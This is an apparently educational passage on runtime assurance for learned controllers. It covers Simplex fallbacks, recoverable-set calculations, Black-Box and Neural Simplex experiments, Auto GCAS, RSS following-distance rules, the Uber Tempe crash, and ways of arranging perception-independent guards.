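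The recoverable set consists of the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. The safety proof works one step at a time. Suppose the system is in the recoverable set. The decision module allows a proposed command only if it has established that the next state is also in the set. Otherwise the fallback acts, and engineers have proved that it keeps the system in the set. The system therefore stays in the recoverable set, which contains no unsafe states.

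This argument uses facts about the decision module and the fallback but none about the unverified controller, which is why the proof has to cover only those two. The controller could be a trained network, a person or a random number generator. The proof does need the engineers' model of how the system responds to commands, and Sha lists three further properties that they must verify:

- *Protection* means that faults in the unverified software can't corrupt the fallback or the software that does the switching. Partitioning provides this.
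- *Timeliness* means that the fallback always gets to run when it needs to.
- *Fault tolerance* means that the fallback works correctly despite every fault that the designers have assumed can happen.

Sha also argues for keeping the fallback simple, and Foo summarises the argument as a formula. If a program has logical complexity C (roughly, the number of cases that somebody has to check) and its developers spend effort E on it, the chance that it runs for time t without failing is e^(−kCt/E), where k is a constant. If a complex program has a 90% chance of running for some period without failing, a program with a tenth of the complexity, built with the same effort, has a 99% chance. The formula comes from plausible postulates, such as "complexity breeds bugs", and not from measurements, so it is better evidence that simplicity improves reliability than of how much it does.

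### The Boeing 777's two controllers

Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose flight control software includes two controllers. Boeing developed the normal controller specifically for the 777. It is complex and optimises handling over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. Control laws are the formulas that turn pilot inputs and sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces. Sha's rule is that the normal controller should keep the 777 within the secondary controller's stability envelope, so that the secondary controller can take over at any time.

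The 777 shows that airliner designers accept this arrangement, but it is an easy test because the normal controller is flight-critical software, which Boeing had to develop to a strict standard anyway. The secondary controller therefore backs up a part that was already well protected. The secondary control laws also had a long service record, though on a different aircraft.

Two of Sha's other examples involve parts with less evidence behind them. In one, a flight guidance system too complex to certify above level C sends steering commands to an autopilot certified to level A. In the other, a patient recovering from surgery presses a button for more morphine from a pump. Nobody can verify the patient, who may ask for a lethal amount, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

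### Calculating the recoverable set

Engineers begin with the system's limits, such as a maximum engine speed or tilt angle. If they plot every possible state as a point, each limit is a straight boundary, and together the boundaries enclose the allowed states. Switching to the backup controller at a boundary would be too late. Foo compares it to trying to stop a car just before it hits a wall.

Let the vector x hold the system's deviations from its target state, such as errors in angle and speed. For many systems near their target, a linear equation describes the motion well:

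dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here u is the command, and the matrices A and B describe the physics. A simple fallback sets u = Kx, which means that it pushes back in proportion to the deviations. Substituting this gives the fallback's closed loop, the behaviour of the system with the fallback in control:

dx/dt = (A + BK)x = Mx

The next step is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always decreases while the fallback is in control. For a marble rolling in a bowl with friction, total energy is such a function. The marble never regains energy, so it can't climb higher than its current energy allows. For a linear system, engineers look for a function V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive everywhere except at the target. V decreases everywhere except at the target if MᵀP + PM is negative definite, the matrix equivalent of a negative number.

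The states with V(x) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid around the target. Once the fallback takes over inside it, V only decreases, so the system stays inside and settles towards the target. The ellipsoid must also fit within the limits. For a limit of the form aᵀx ≤ 1, the largest value of aᵀx in the ellipsoid is √(aᵀP⁻¹a), so the ellipsoid satisfies the limit if aᵀP⁻¹a ≤ 1. The fallback's motors add more limits of this form, because they can't deliver an arbitrarily large Kx.

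Many ellipsoids satisfy these conditions, and engineers want the largest, because it leaves the unverified controller the most room. Written in terms of Q = P⁻¹, all the conditions are linear in Q:

MQ + QMᵀ negative definite, and aᵀQa ≤ 1 for every limit.

The volume of the ellipsoid grows with the determinant of Q. Maximising the volume under these conditions is a convex problem, so any local maximum is also the global maximum, and standard software finds it reliably.

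The decision module switches to the backup controller if the next step could take the system outside the ellipsoid. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues list three ways to check this. Engineers can shrink the ellipsoid by the maximum distance the system can move in one control period, and have the module switch as soon as the state leaves the smaller set. If the system is predictable enough, the module can instead simulate the proposed command for one period. Otherwise, it can calculate every state the system might reach in that period and check whether any is outside the ellipsoid.

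An ellipsoid never fills the corners of a region with straight sides, so it leaves out some states from which the fallback could recover. The proof still holds, but the system switches earlier than it has to. The method also needs a good linear model. Chemical processes often have no precise model, and Foo notes that engineers may have to establish the recoverable set by experiment. The proof then depends on test evidence.

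### A vehicle approaching an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle is driving at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback brakes at 5 m/s² until the vehicle stops, and the decision module checks the situation every 0.1 seconds. The motor can't accelerate the vehicle at more than 2 m/s², whatever the unverified controller commands.

Braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2 × 5), which is 10 metres at 10 m/s. The recoverable set is all states in which the obstacle is at least the braking distance away. The fallback keeps the vehicle in this set because braking reduces the distance to the obstacle and the braking distance at the same rate.

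It would be a mistake to switch at 10 metres, though, because the vehicle could pass that point between two checks while still accelerating. The decision module has to assume the worst about the next 0.1 seconds:

- The vehicle travels up to 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 metres.
- Its speed rises to as much as 10.2 m/s, from which braking takes 10.2²/10 = 10.40 metres.

It must therefore switch when the obstacle is nearer than 1.01 + 10.40 = 11.41 metres. If the obstacle is 11.5 metres away, the controller can stay in control for another 0.1 seconds, because at least 10.49 metres will then remain and braking takes 10.40 metres.

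The 11.41 metres allows for any command the controller might give. A decision module that receives the actual command can switch later. If the controller commands gentle braking at 1 m/s², the vehicle will travel 0.995 metres in the next period and end up at 9.9 m/s, from which it can stop in 9.80 metres. The controller can therefore keep control until the obstacle is 10.80 metres away.

### Checking the backup plan at run time

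The calculation for an ellipsoid works for linear systems with linear limits. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that there is no direct way to build a verified fallback and decision module when the physics is nonlinear. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.) Their design doesn't require anyone to prove the fallback safe in advance. The decision module checks each backup plan that the fallback produces, while the system is running:

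1. The unverified controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback planner, which nobody has verified either, extends the command into a complete plan, such as "do this, then steer to the side of the road and stop".
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the system would remain safe throughout the plan and indefinitely afterwards, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command.
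4. If the plan fails the check or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

The system always has a safe plan stored, because the decision module only replaces one safe plan with another. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, as long as the decision module is correct and there is a safe plan to begin with. This requires an accurate physical model, as the original Simplex did.

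The same proof would hold for a decision module that rejected every command, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove a property they call transparency. If the unverified controller only proposes commands from which recovery is possible, and the planner and decision module perform as well as possible, the controller's commands always go through unchanged.

A more demanding test of Black-Box Simplex simulated F-16 fighters flying towards each other from points around a circle. The fallback planner used small neural networks that compress the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. When three aircraft followed the networks' advisories directly, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500 feet that counts as a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, using the same networks and a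 required separation of 1,500 feet, kept the aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart.

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone diverted the aircraft so widely that they never came closer than 5,342 feet to each other. Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet, keeping them much nearer to the main controller's direct routes. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone were unsafe again, while Black-Box Simplex kept a minimum separation of 1,500.5 feet. The aircraft circled as if at a roundabout, although nobody had programmed that.

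The check's computing time is a limitation. On a laptop, the test software simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, simulating 15 aircraft one after another would cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between commands, while crossing the circle took nearly two minutes. Parallel processors or faster code would help, but the result is better evidence that the logic works than that the system is ready to install in an aircraft. The robots in the other case study have simpler physics, and the check took about two milliseconds for seven of them, even when it allowed for sensor errors or small disturbances.

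Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, found that the robots could stay safe without reaching their destinations. Each robot had to cross a circle to the opposite side, but when the decision module rejected a plan, all of them moved outwards again. The main controller then drove them back towards the centre, the decision module rejected its plan again, and the cycle repeated. On average, 42% of robots reached their destinations in groups of 11, compared with 8% in groups of 12 and none in groups of 13 or more.

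They instead switched only as many robots as necessary to the stored plan, while the others continued. The success rate rose to 94% with 13 robots and to 59% with 16. Sheikhi and colleagues also warn that the architecture is a poor choice if the checks often run out of time, because the system then spends too long on its backup plans.

### Retraining the controller and handing back control

In the original Simplex, once the unverified controller proposes an unrecoverable command, the decision module switches to the backup, and the unverified controller stays disabled until somebody turns it back on. This is reasonable when testing new software but inconvenient for a robot that has to finish a task. Neural Simplex, which Phan and colleagues designed for neural-network controllers, retrains the network while the backup is in control and hands control back automatically.

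While the fallback is in control, the network keeps proposing commands, but the system doesn't execute them. Instead, it simulates each one for a single step, penalises the network if the result would have been unrecoverable, and updates the network's weights. This retraining doesn't weaken the safety proof, because the proof doesn't depend on the network's past performance.

Control returns to the network only when the system is well inside the recoverable set, since otherwise the two controllers might keep switching back and forth. In one case study, a simulated rover moved at up to 0.8 m/s among 12 obstacles, with a fallback that braked and then turned in a safe direction. At full speed, the rover needed 0.2 metres to stop, and the designers added a safety distance of 0.2 metres and another 0.01 metres for gaps between sensors. The fallback took over if the network's next command would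 leave the rover at full speed with less than 0.41 metres of clearance. The network regained control when the clearance reached 0.81 metres, which guaranteed it at least a few steps before another switch.

The decision module switched to the fallback in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the rover spent about 71,000 time steps under the fallback's control. Phan and colleagues then tested the network by itself from 1,000 starting positions, counting a run as failed if the network proposed an unrecoverable command. Failures fell from 100 runs before the retraining to 8 afterwards, and the number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped much less than the 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on the situations in which the network had been failing. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, and Phan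 and colleagues say that the network performed well but not perfectly when they moved the obstacles.

In a separate experiment, Phan and colleagues used a simulated inverted pendulum to compare two ways of training a network behind a guard. In the first, whenever the network proposed an unrecoverable command, the system replaced it with the fallback's command and trained the network on that. In the second, the system penalised the network for its own command and ended the run safely. They then tested the networks without the guard from 1,000 starting positions. Networks trained the first way proposed an unrecoverable command in every run, typically within about 15 steps, while those trained the second way never did in 500 steps. The result was the same with two training algorithms, so a network may learn to depend on a guard that simply corrects its mistakes.

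Their other case study was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose dangerously, and the pump cannot take a dose back, so the fallback can only stop pumping. A state is therefore recoverable only if glucose would stay above 4 mmol/L with the pump off, given the insulin already in the body. The decision module has to reject an unsafe dose well before glucose is low. Phan and colleagues deliberately used a poorly trained network, which triggered a switch in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs. After retraining took effect, the remaining 9,600 runs had no switches.

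### Drones, fighters and spacecraft

ASTM F3269 is an ASTM International standard for applying runtime assurance to aircraft. Runtime assurance means checking an unverified component during operation and intervening when a safety condition is at risk. The first version, published in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision widened the scope. In the standard's architecture, a safety monitor watches a "complex function", which developers can't practically certify by the usual methods, and a switch can hand control to one or more recovery functions.

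An inspection drone might use a trained network to choose its route around a bridge. The monitor could check the drone's distance from the bridge and from the edge of its permitted area, and the recovery function could make the drone hover, return or land. Developers who follow the standard's architecture still have to work out the monitor's limits and show that the recovery function works from every state in which it may take over.

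In the system with the longest record of saving lives, the unverified controller is a human pilot. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious from high acceleration. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) locates the aircraft by satellite navigation and compares its projected path with a digital map of the terrain. To avoid a crash, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA, this recovery starts at the last instant.

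The timing follows from a design requirement set out by Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's fighter command, that the system activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground. This is the same idea as transparency in Black-Box Simplex. A fallback that took over during ordinary low flying would interfere with the mission, and pilots might turn it off.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the system made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours of research tests. This evidence is more practical to collect than billions of failure-free hours, and it is relevant because a fallback has to work only when it is needed. If all 1,600 recoveries succeeded and were typical of real emergencies, the testers could claim with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about once in 530 activations. If pilots need it once in 100,000 hours, it would fail when needed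 less than once in 50 million hours. This estimate depends heavily on the recoveries being typical, and they may not be, since test pilots choose their manoeuvres.

The Air Force began installing the system in F-16s in September 2014 and in F-35s in 2019. Its first save, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, was of a pilot in a steep strafing attack. The magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes another case, in which the system recovered the aircraft of an allied country's pilot who had lost consciousness during training. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also claims the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. That estimate comes from the system's developer, and the number of saves can't confirm it without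 the number of crashes the system failed to prevent.

Auto GCAS guards against one hazard, hitting the ground, using a map that changes slowly. A separate system handles collisions with other aircraft, and the laboratory has developed a third that combines the two. Combining them matters because a pull-up that avoids a mountain could lead into another aircraft.

Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* how they moved a neural network that controls a satellite's orientation from simulation to tests in orbit. Controlling orientation was a cautious choice because a mistake is less likely to cause a collision than a mistake in steering the satellite's path, though it may still turn the solar panels away from the sun or the antenna away from the ground.

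The network first controlled a simulated satellite, then did so from the actual flight processor, and then with real control hardware attached. During flight, a monitor checks the network's internal activity for signs that its performance is about to deteriorate, while runtime assurance enforces hard limits. The network doesn't change in flight and always gives the same output for the same input. Hobbs and colleagues note that such networks are usually small, with two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 units each. They still consider formal verification impractical for complex spacecraft control, because available methods handle only small problems over short periods.

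Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models, including language models. In their design, the large models help interpret the surroundings and make plans, but they don't control the machine directly. The proposal is a research agenda and has no record of real-world use like Auto GCAS's.

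### When switching doesn't help

The recoverable set is only as accurate as the model used to compute it. In the vehicle example, if the road is wet and the brakes achieve 2.5 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² the designers assumed, the decision module still switches at 11.41 metres. In the worst case, the vehicle starts braking at 10.2 m/s with 10.40 metres left and hits the obstacle at 7.2 m/s, even though every part of the software has worked as specified. Damage can also make the model inaccurate. For example, a jammed control surface changes how an aircraft responds to the fallback. R-Simplex, one of the Simplex variants listed in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), uses a fallback designed to tolerate some physical failures, but engineers have to decide which failures to include.

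Late sensing causes a similar problem. If the distance reading is 0.2 seconds old, the vehicle may have been speeding up for 0.3 seconds by the time the fallback takes over. The correct switching distance is then 14.33 metres. A decision module that ignores the delay and uses 11.41 metres can let the vehicle hit the obstacle at 5.4 m/s. Engineers can allow for the delay if they know its maximum. This is harder if the distance comes from a trained network that processes camera images, because the network's error can be arbitrarily large.

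Pessimistic assumptions can avoid both problems, but they shrink the recoverable set. If the designers allow for ice and assume braking at only 1 m/s², the vehicle has to switch at 53 metres. With a stationary queue 30 metres ahead, it could never go faster than about 7.4 m/s, even on a dry road. The fallback would be in control much of the time, and the unverified controller would add little. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about Simplex in general, that the unverified controller's freedom depends on how tightly engineers can calculate the fallback's region. Its method prepares several fallbacks for a mobile robot and calculates the region at run time to suit the conditions. In the vehicle example, this would mean using the 53-metre limit only when there is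 ice, which requires a reliable way to detect ice.

Frequent switching also makes the system less reliable. If a fallback fails once in 1,000 activations and the controller needs it once in 1,000 hours, the system fails about once in a million hours. With a worse controller that needs the fallback every hour, the system fails about once in 1,000 hours. The strict proof leaves this out because it assumes that the fallback always works, but real brakes and processors sometimes fail. The quality of the unverified controller therefore still affects safety, and the drop from 100 to 8 in the rover experiment was useful for safety as well as performance.

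A system can also stay in its recoverable set and still fail at its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing runtime assurance focuses on protecting the vehicle, for instance by avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints within its remaining budget. A delivery drone could avoid every building and still use too much of its battery to get home, and then it may not be able to land safely either.

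Finally, some systems have no safe fallback. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car can pull over, a drone can fly to the nearest emergency landing site, and a group of fixed-wing aircraft can fly in separate circles until people intervene. Circling is permanently safe in the proof, but real aircraft run out of fuel, so it only gives people time to find a better plan. A car that stops in a tunnel may be hit from behind. If a pedestrian steps out eight metres in front of the example vehicle, the state is already outside the recoverable set when the sensor first detects the pedestrian, and no switching rule can help. The designers can prevent that only by limiting the vehicle's speed wherever a pedestrian might be hidden from view.

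A surgical robot cutting through an artery can't make the patient safe by stopping halfway, and it can't reverse the cut. Unless a surgeon is ready to take over, the robot has no safe backup to switch to once the cut has begun, so its commands need checking before the first one takes effect.

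## Checking a learned component's actions before they take effect

A guard can compare each command with explicit rules, such as "never enter this zone" or "never follow a car more closely than this", and block any command that breaks one before it takes effect. As in Simplex, the learned component can be completely opaque, provided that the rules cover the hazards and the guard has correct facts to apply them to. On a public road, getting correct facts is harder than writing rules that cover the hazards.

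Automated vehicles often use an arrangement called doer/checker/fallback. The doer is the complex driving software, which may be a trained network. Several times a second, it proposes a path for the next few seconds. The checker predicts where the vehicle and other road users would be if the vehicle followed that path, then approves or rejects it. If the checker rejects the path, or if the doer or checker stops working, the fallback brings the vehicle to a safe state, perhaps by stopping on the hard shoulder. The doer can have a low integrity level only if the checker and fallback together meet the full level required.

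The three roles are the same as in Simplex, and the checker's rules again describe a recoverable set. But the Simplex controllers in the earlier examples mostly needed to measure their own machine and a few known obstacles. A car's checker also needs to locate everyone else on the road and make assumptions about what they will do.

### A following distance that a guard can enforce

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A car surrounded by traffic can't stop other cars from hitting it, so RSS aims for a car that never *causes* an accident. Its five rules are to avoid hitting the car in front, not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on right of way, to take care where visibility is limited, and to avoid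 any collision that the car can avoid without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance between a rear car travelling at v and a front car travelling at u:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B), or zero if this is negative.

Here ρ is the rear car's response time and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. After that it brakes at b or harder, and B is the hardest braking that it expects from the front car. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s²:

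- During the response time, the rear car covers up to 30 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 15.25 metres and reaches 31 m/s.
- Braking from 31 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 31²/8 = 120.1 metres.
- The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 30²/16 = 56.25 metres.

The rear car therefore needs a gap of 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25 ≈ 79 metres. If the gap becomes smaller, the rear car may do anything for half a second except accelerate harder than 2 m/s². It must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again, and if it stops first, it must stay stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction, from one safe moment to the next, that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B.

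The guard can apply the rule to each nearby vehicle separately and enforce the strictest limit, which keeps the calculation small. This works only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, that could conflict with the requirement to brake for the car ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other, so it is feasible to prove the logic of this kind of guard correct.

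The proof doesn't determine the numbers. A gap of 79 metres is 2.6 seconds at 30 m/s, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that motorway drivers commonly keep much less than 45 metres. If the rear car can rely on braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, it needs only 39 metres. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the expected 8, it stops in 11 metres less, and a car following at exactly 79 metres can hit it at up to 9.5 m/s. The most cautious choice is to treat every car ahead as stationary, but that requires 135 metres, and traffic couldn't flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, which amounts to deciding which behaviour by other drivers a car may ignore.

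Showing that a car is never at fault also doesn't show that it rarely kills anyone. Under RSS, a car may approach a crossing at normal speed, and it isn't responsible if a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop. A car on a motorway may also assume that the vehicle ahead isn't hiding a stationary one, so if the vehicle ahead swerves at the last moment, the car may hit the stationary vehicle without having broken any rule. A safety case that makes a claim about deaths has to count such crashes, whoever is to blame.

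### When the lead car is missing

The formula needs the speed and distance of the vehicle in front. If the perception system misses that vehicle, the guard has no distance to enforce, so it will approve 30 m/s, or full acceleration, towards a lorry standing 60 metres away. The guard is working as specified and the proof is still correct, so verifying the guard further wouldn't help.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two models that a guard needs. The *domain model* describes how things behave, such as how fast a car can brake or a pedestrian can run, and engineers can write and check it. The *local model* describes what is around the vehicle at the moment. In most automated vehicles, trained networks build the local model from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). If the guard uses the same local model as the component it checks, both will miss a pedestrian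 who is absent from that model. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of RSS and similar proposals. The main weakness of checking actions is that errors in the perception the guard depends on also become errors in the guard.

A perception system can detect an object and still cause the guard to make the wrong decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. The car needs to brake at 3 m/s² immediately if the vehicle is in its lane, but needn't brake if the vehicle is at the roadside. The two positions may be only five metres apart, which is under 3.5% of the distance, so a sensing system that looks accurate on average can still confuse them.

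Their solution is to build three sensing subsystems independently, using different technologies, and take a majority vote on whether the situation is dangerous. How much this helps depends on how often the subsystems fail together, which the next section covers.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo sport utility vehicle (SUV) travelling at about 44 mph under the control of Uber's driving software, with an operator in the driver's seat. The official record is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the US accident investigators whose findings on MCAS appear above. It includes what the software recorded about the woman:

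| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
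| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never classified her as one or predicted that she would cross. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving sideways. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

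Uber's software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the software was allowed to apply. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had programmed the software to suppress braking for one second in such emergencies, so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The SUV covered about 19 metres in that second. The software then sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, which happened at 39 mph.

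By a rough calculation from the record, a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left the SUV enough room to stop. It was about 48 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 42, even with Uber's limits on braking (7 m/s²) and on how quickly braking could build up. But if Uber had added an RSS guard that read the same local model, the guard would have received a bicycle staying in the next lane at that moment, and the rule for following distance would not have triggered.

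The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was a guard with its own sensing and could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The NTSB concluded that switching the system off had removed a layer of redundancy.

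That left the operator as the only safeguard, and she was looking down at her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber later made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and allowed maximum braking even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

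### Guards that need no learned perception

A guard can avoid the shared-perception problem by enforcing a rule that doesn't depend on recognising objects. The clearest example is a geofence, a boundary that a vehicle must not cross. Suppose a trained network flies a drone over an empty test range, and the drone is safe anywhere inside the boundary. The guard then needs only the drone's position and speed, which conventional navigation equipment provides, and a conventional guidance system can turn the drone back. Bloomfield and Rushby call this arrangement *assuredly guarded* because neither the guard's inputs nor its actions involve machine learning.

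If the drone flies at 15 m/s, brakes at 3 m/s² and has a position error of up to 5 m, the guard must act at least 42.5 m inside the boundary, plus the distance the drone travels during any delay.

A geofence can be this simple because somebody has already dealt with the hazards inside it. If people wander onto the range, the drone can hit them without crossing the boundary. Uber's software was also restricted by location, and operators could switch it on only on routes the company had mapped in advance. The restriction worked, but the crash happened on a permitted road.

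Designers can sometimes restrict a system's task so that a simple guard is enough, though the system can then do less. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track, because it would need sophisticated perception to run among other traffic. Industrial robots often work inside physical or virtual cages for a similar reason.

### What emergency braking costs

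Most cars share the road with other traffic, and the nearest thing they have to a simple guard is automatic emergency braking. In its basic form, this combines a radar with a model of how quickly the car can stop. US regulators require it on new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider strong assurance feasible if engineers limit the claim to a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph. They also raise several objections to relying on automatic emergency braking.

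The guard can brake when there is no danger, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind. Making the guard less sensitive reduces false alarms but increases the chance that it reacts too late, as Uber's one-second delay did.

The guard also acts late and harshly. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the main driving system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The guard, an emergency braking system, detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. To avoid such interventions, the driving software has to take the guard's behaviour into account, and may have to reject a safe and efficient manoeuvre because it would trigger the brakes.

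Emergency braking covers few of the ways a car can cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a classification of 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers that used 37 categories, and automated drivers may make different kinds of mistakes. The American Automobile Association found in tests that the emergency braking systems then on sale were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all effective when a car approached from the side at an intersection. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents of robotaxis obstructing emergency services. Braking can't prevent this harm when a robotaxi blocking a fire engine has already stopped, as it may have.

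The argument for such guards is that accidents begin in many ways but leave few options in the last second, mainly braking or swerving. If so, a guard doesn't need information about how the danger arose, but it still has to detect the danger and choose the right response. For example, braking could be the wrong response to a car coming from the side.

### Eight ways to arrange the guards

A simple guard can be assured, but it is crude. Learned perception lets a guard act earlier and more gently, but that guard can't be assured. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways of using the two kinds of guard. In the table, a *backup guard* is conventional software with conventional sensing, and an *action guard* is conventional software that checks actions against a local model built by AI.

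| | Arrangement | What carries the assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI perceives and acts, with no guard | Nothing except trust in the AI |
| 2 | As 1, with a backup guard | The backup guard |
| 3 | As 1, with an action guard that shares the AI's local model | Nothing, because the shared model may be wrong |
| 4 | Both the backup guard and the action guard | The backup guard; the action guard reduces how often it has to act |
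| 5 | As 3, but the action guard has its own AI perception and local model | Nothing, because neither model is assured |
| 6 | As 3, but two different AI perception systems build one shared model | The difference between the two systems, which gives weak assurance |
| 7 | As 6, with a backup guard | The backup guard; the rest gives some assurance that it will rarely have to act |
| 8 | As 7, with several backup guards for different driving conditions | The backup guards and the detector that chooses between them |

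Every arrangement with strong assurance includes a backup guard that works without learned perception. Arrangement 5 gives the guard its own perception, but without some comparison between the two models, nobody has grounds to trust either, and the safety case is no stronger than before. That is a little surprising, since this seems to be the obvious remedy for the fault in arrangement 3. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that it may help in practice.

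The AI layers in arrangements 4 and 7 are instead meant to make the backup guard's crude interventions rare enough to tolerate. In the cardboard-box example, a second AI system that treats the box as a possible hazard could change lanes early, so the emergency brakes would not come on. Nuclear plants have similar layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe envelope, and a shutdown system provides the safety guarantee. The limitation system is useful because shutdowns are disruptive and expensive.

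Developers can realistically test this more modest claim. To show with 95% confidence that the backup guard will have to act less than once in 1,000 hours, they need about 3,000 hours without an activation, compared with three billion for the one-in-a-billion target. They also have to show that the backup guard works when needed and covers the hazards that matter. Bloomfield and Rushby say that coverage in particular needs careful justification for a self-driving car. Arrangement 2 can therefore be enough for a drone inside a geofence but not for a taxi.

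Arrangement 8 addresses coverage by dividing the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed and argued to be safe, into much narrower ones called micro-ODDs. In city traffic, the active guard might use forward radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it might look further ahead using cameras with conventional image processing, and slow down gently. Keeping every guard on could cause too many false alarms, so a detector identifies the current conditions and switches to the matching guard.

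The detector then becomes critical, because choosing the city guard on a motorway could leave the car with too little warning. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby thought the detector would probably need machine learning, but that its task seemed simple enough to assure adequately. Their later report suggests that the detector might conceivably work without AI. Either way, assuring perception remains a problem, though a smaller one.

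### Conventional software beside an end-to-end network

Some carmakers are now putting similar combinations into production. NVIDIA, which supplies the driving software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, says the car's core driving uses an end-to-end network, a single trained system that turns sensor data into a driving path without separate hand-written stages. It says a "parallel classical safety stack", a second complete set of driving software, runs alongside the network and adds guardrails. NVIDIA claims that this design provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, and makes the system predictable and verifiable. These are a supplier's claims about its own product, and the design shouldn't get credit in a safety case without evidence for them.

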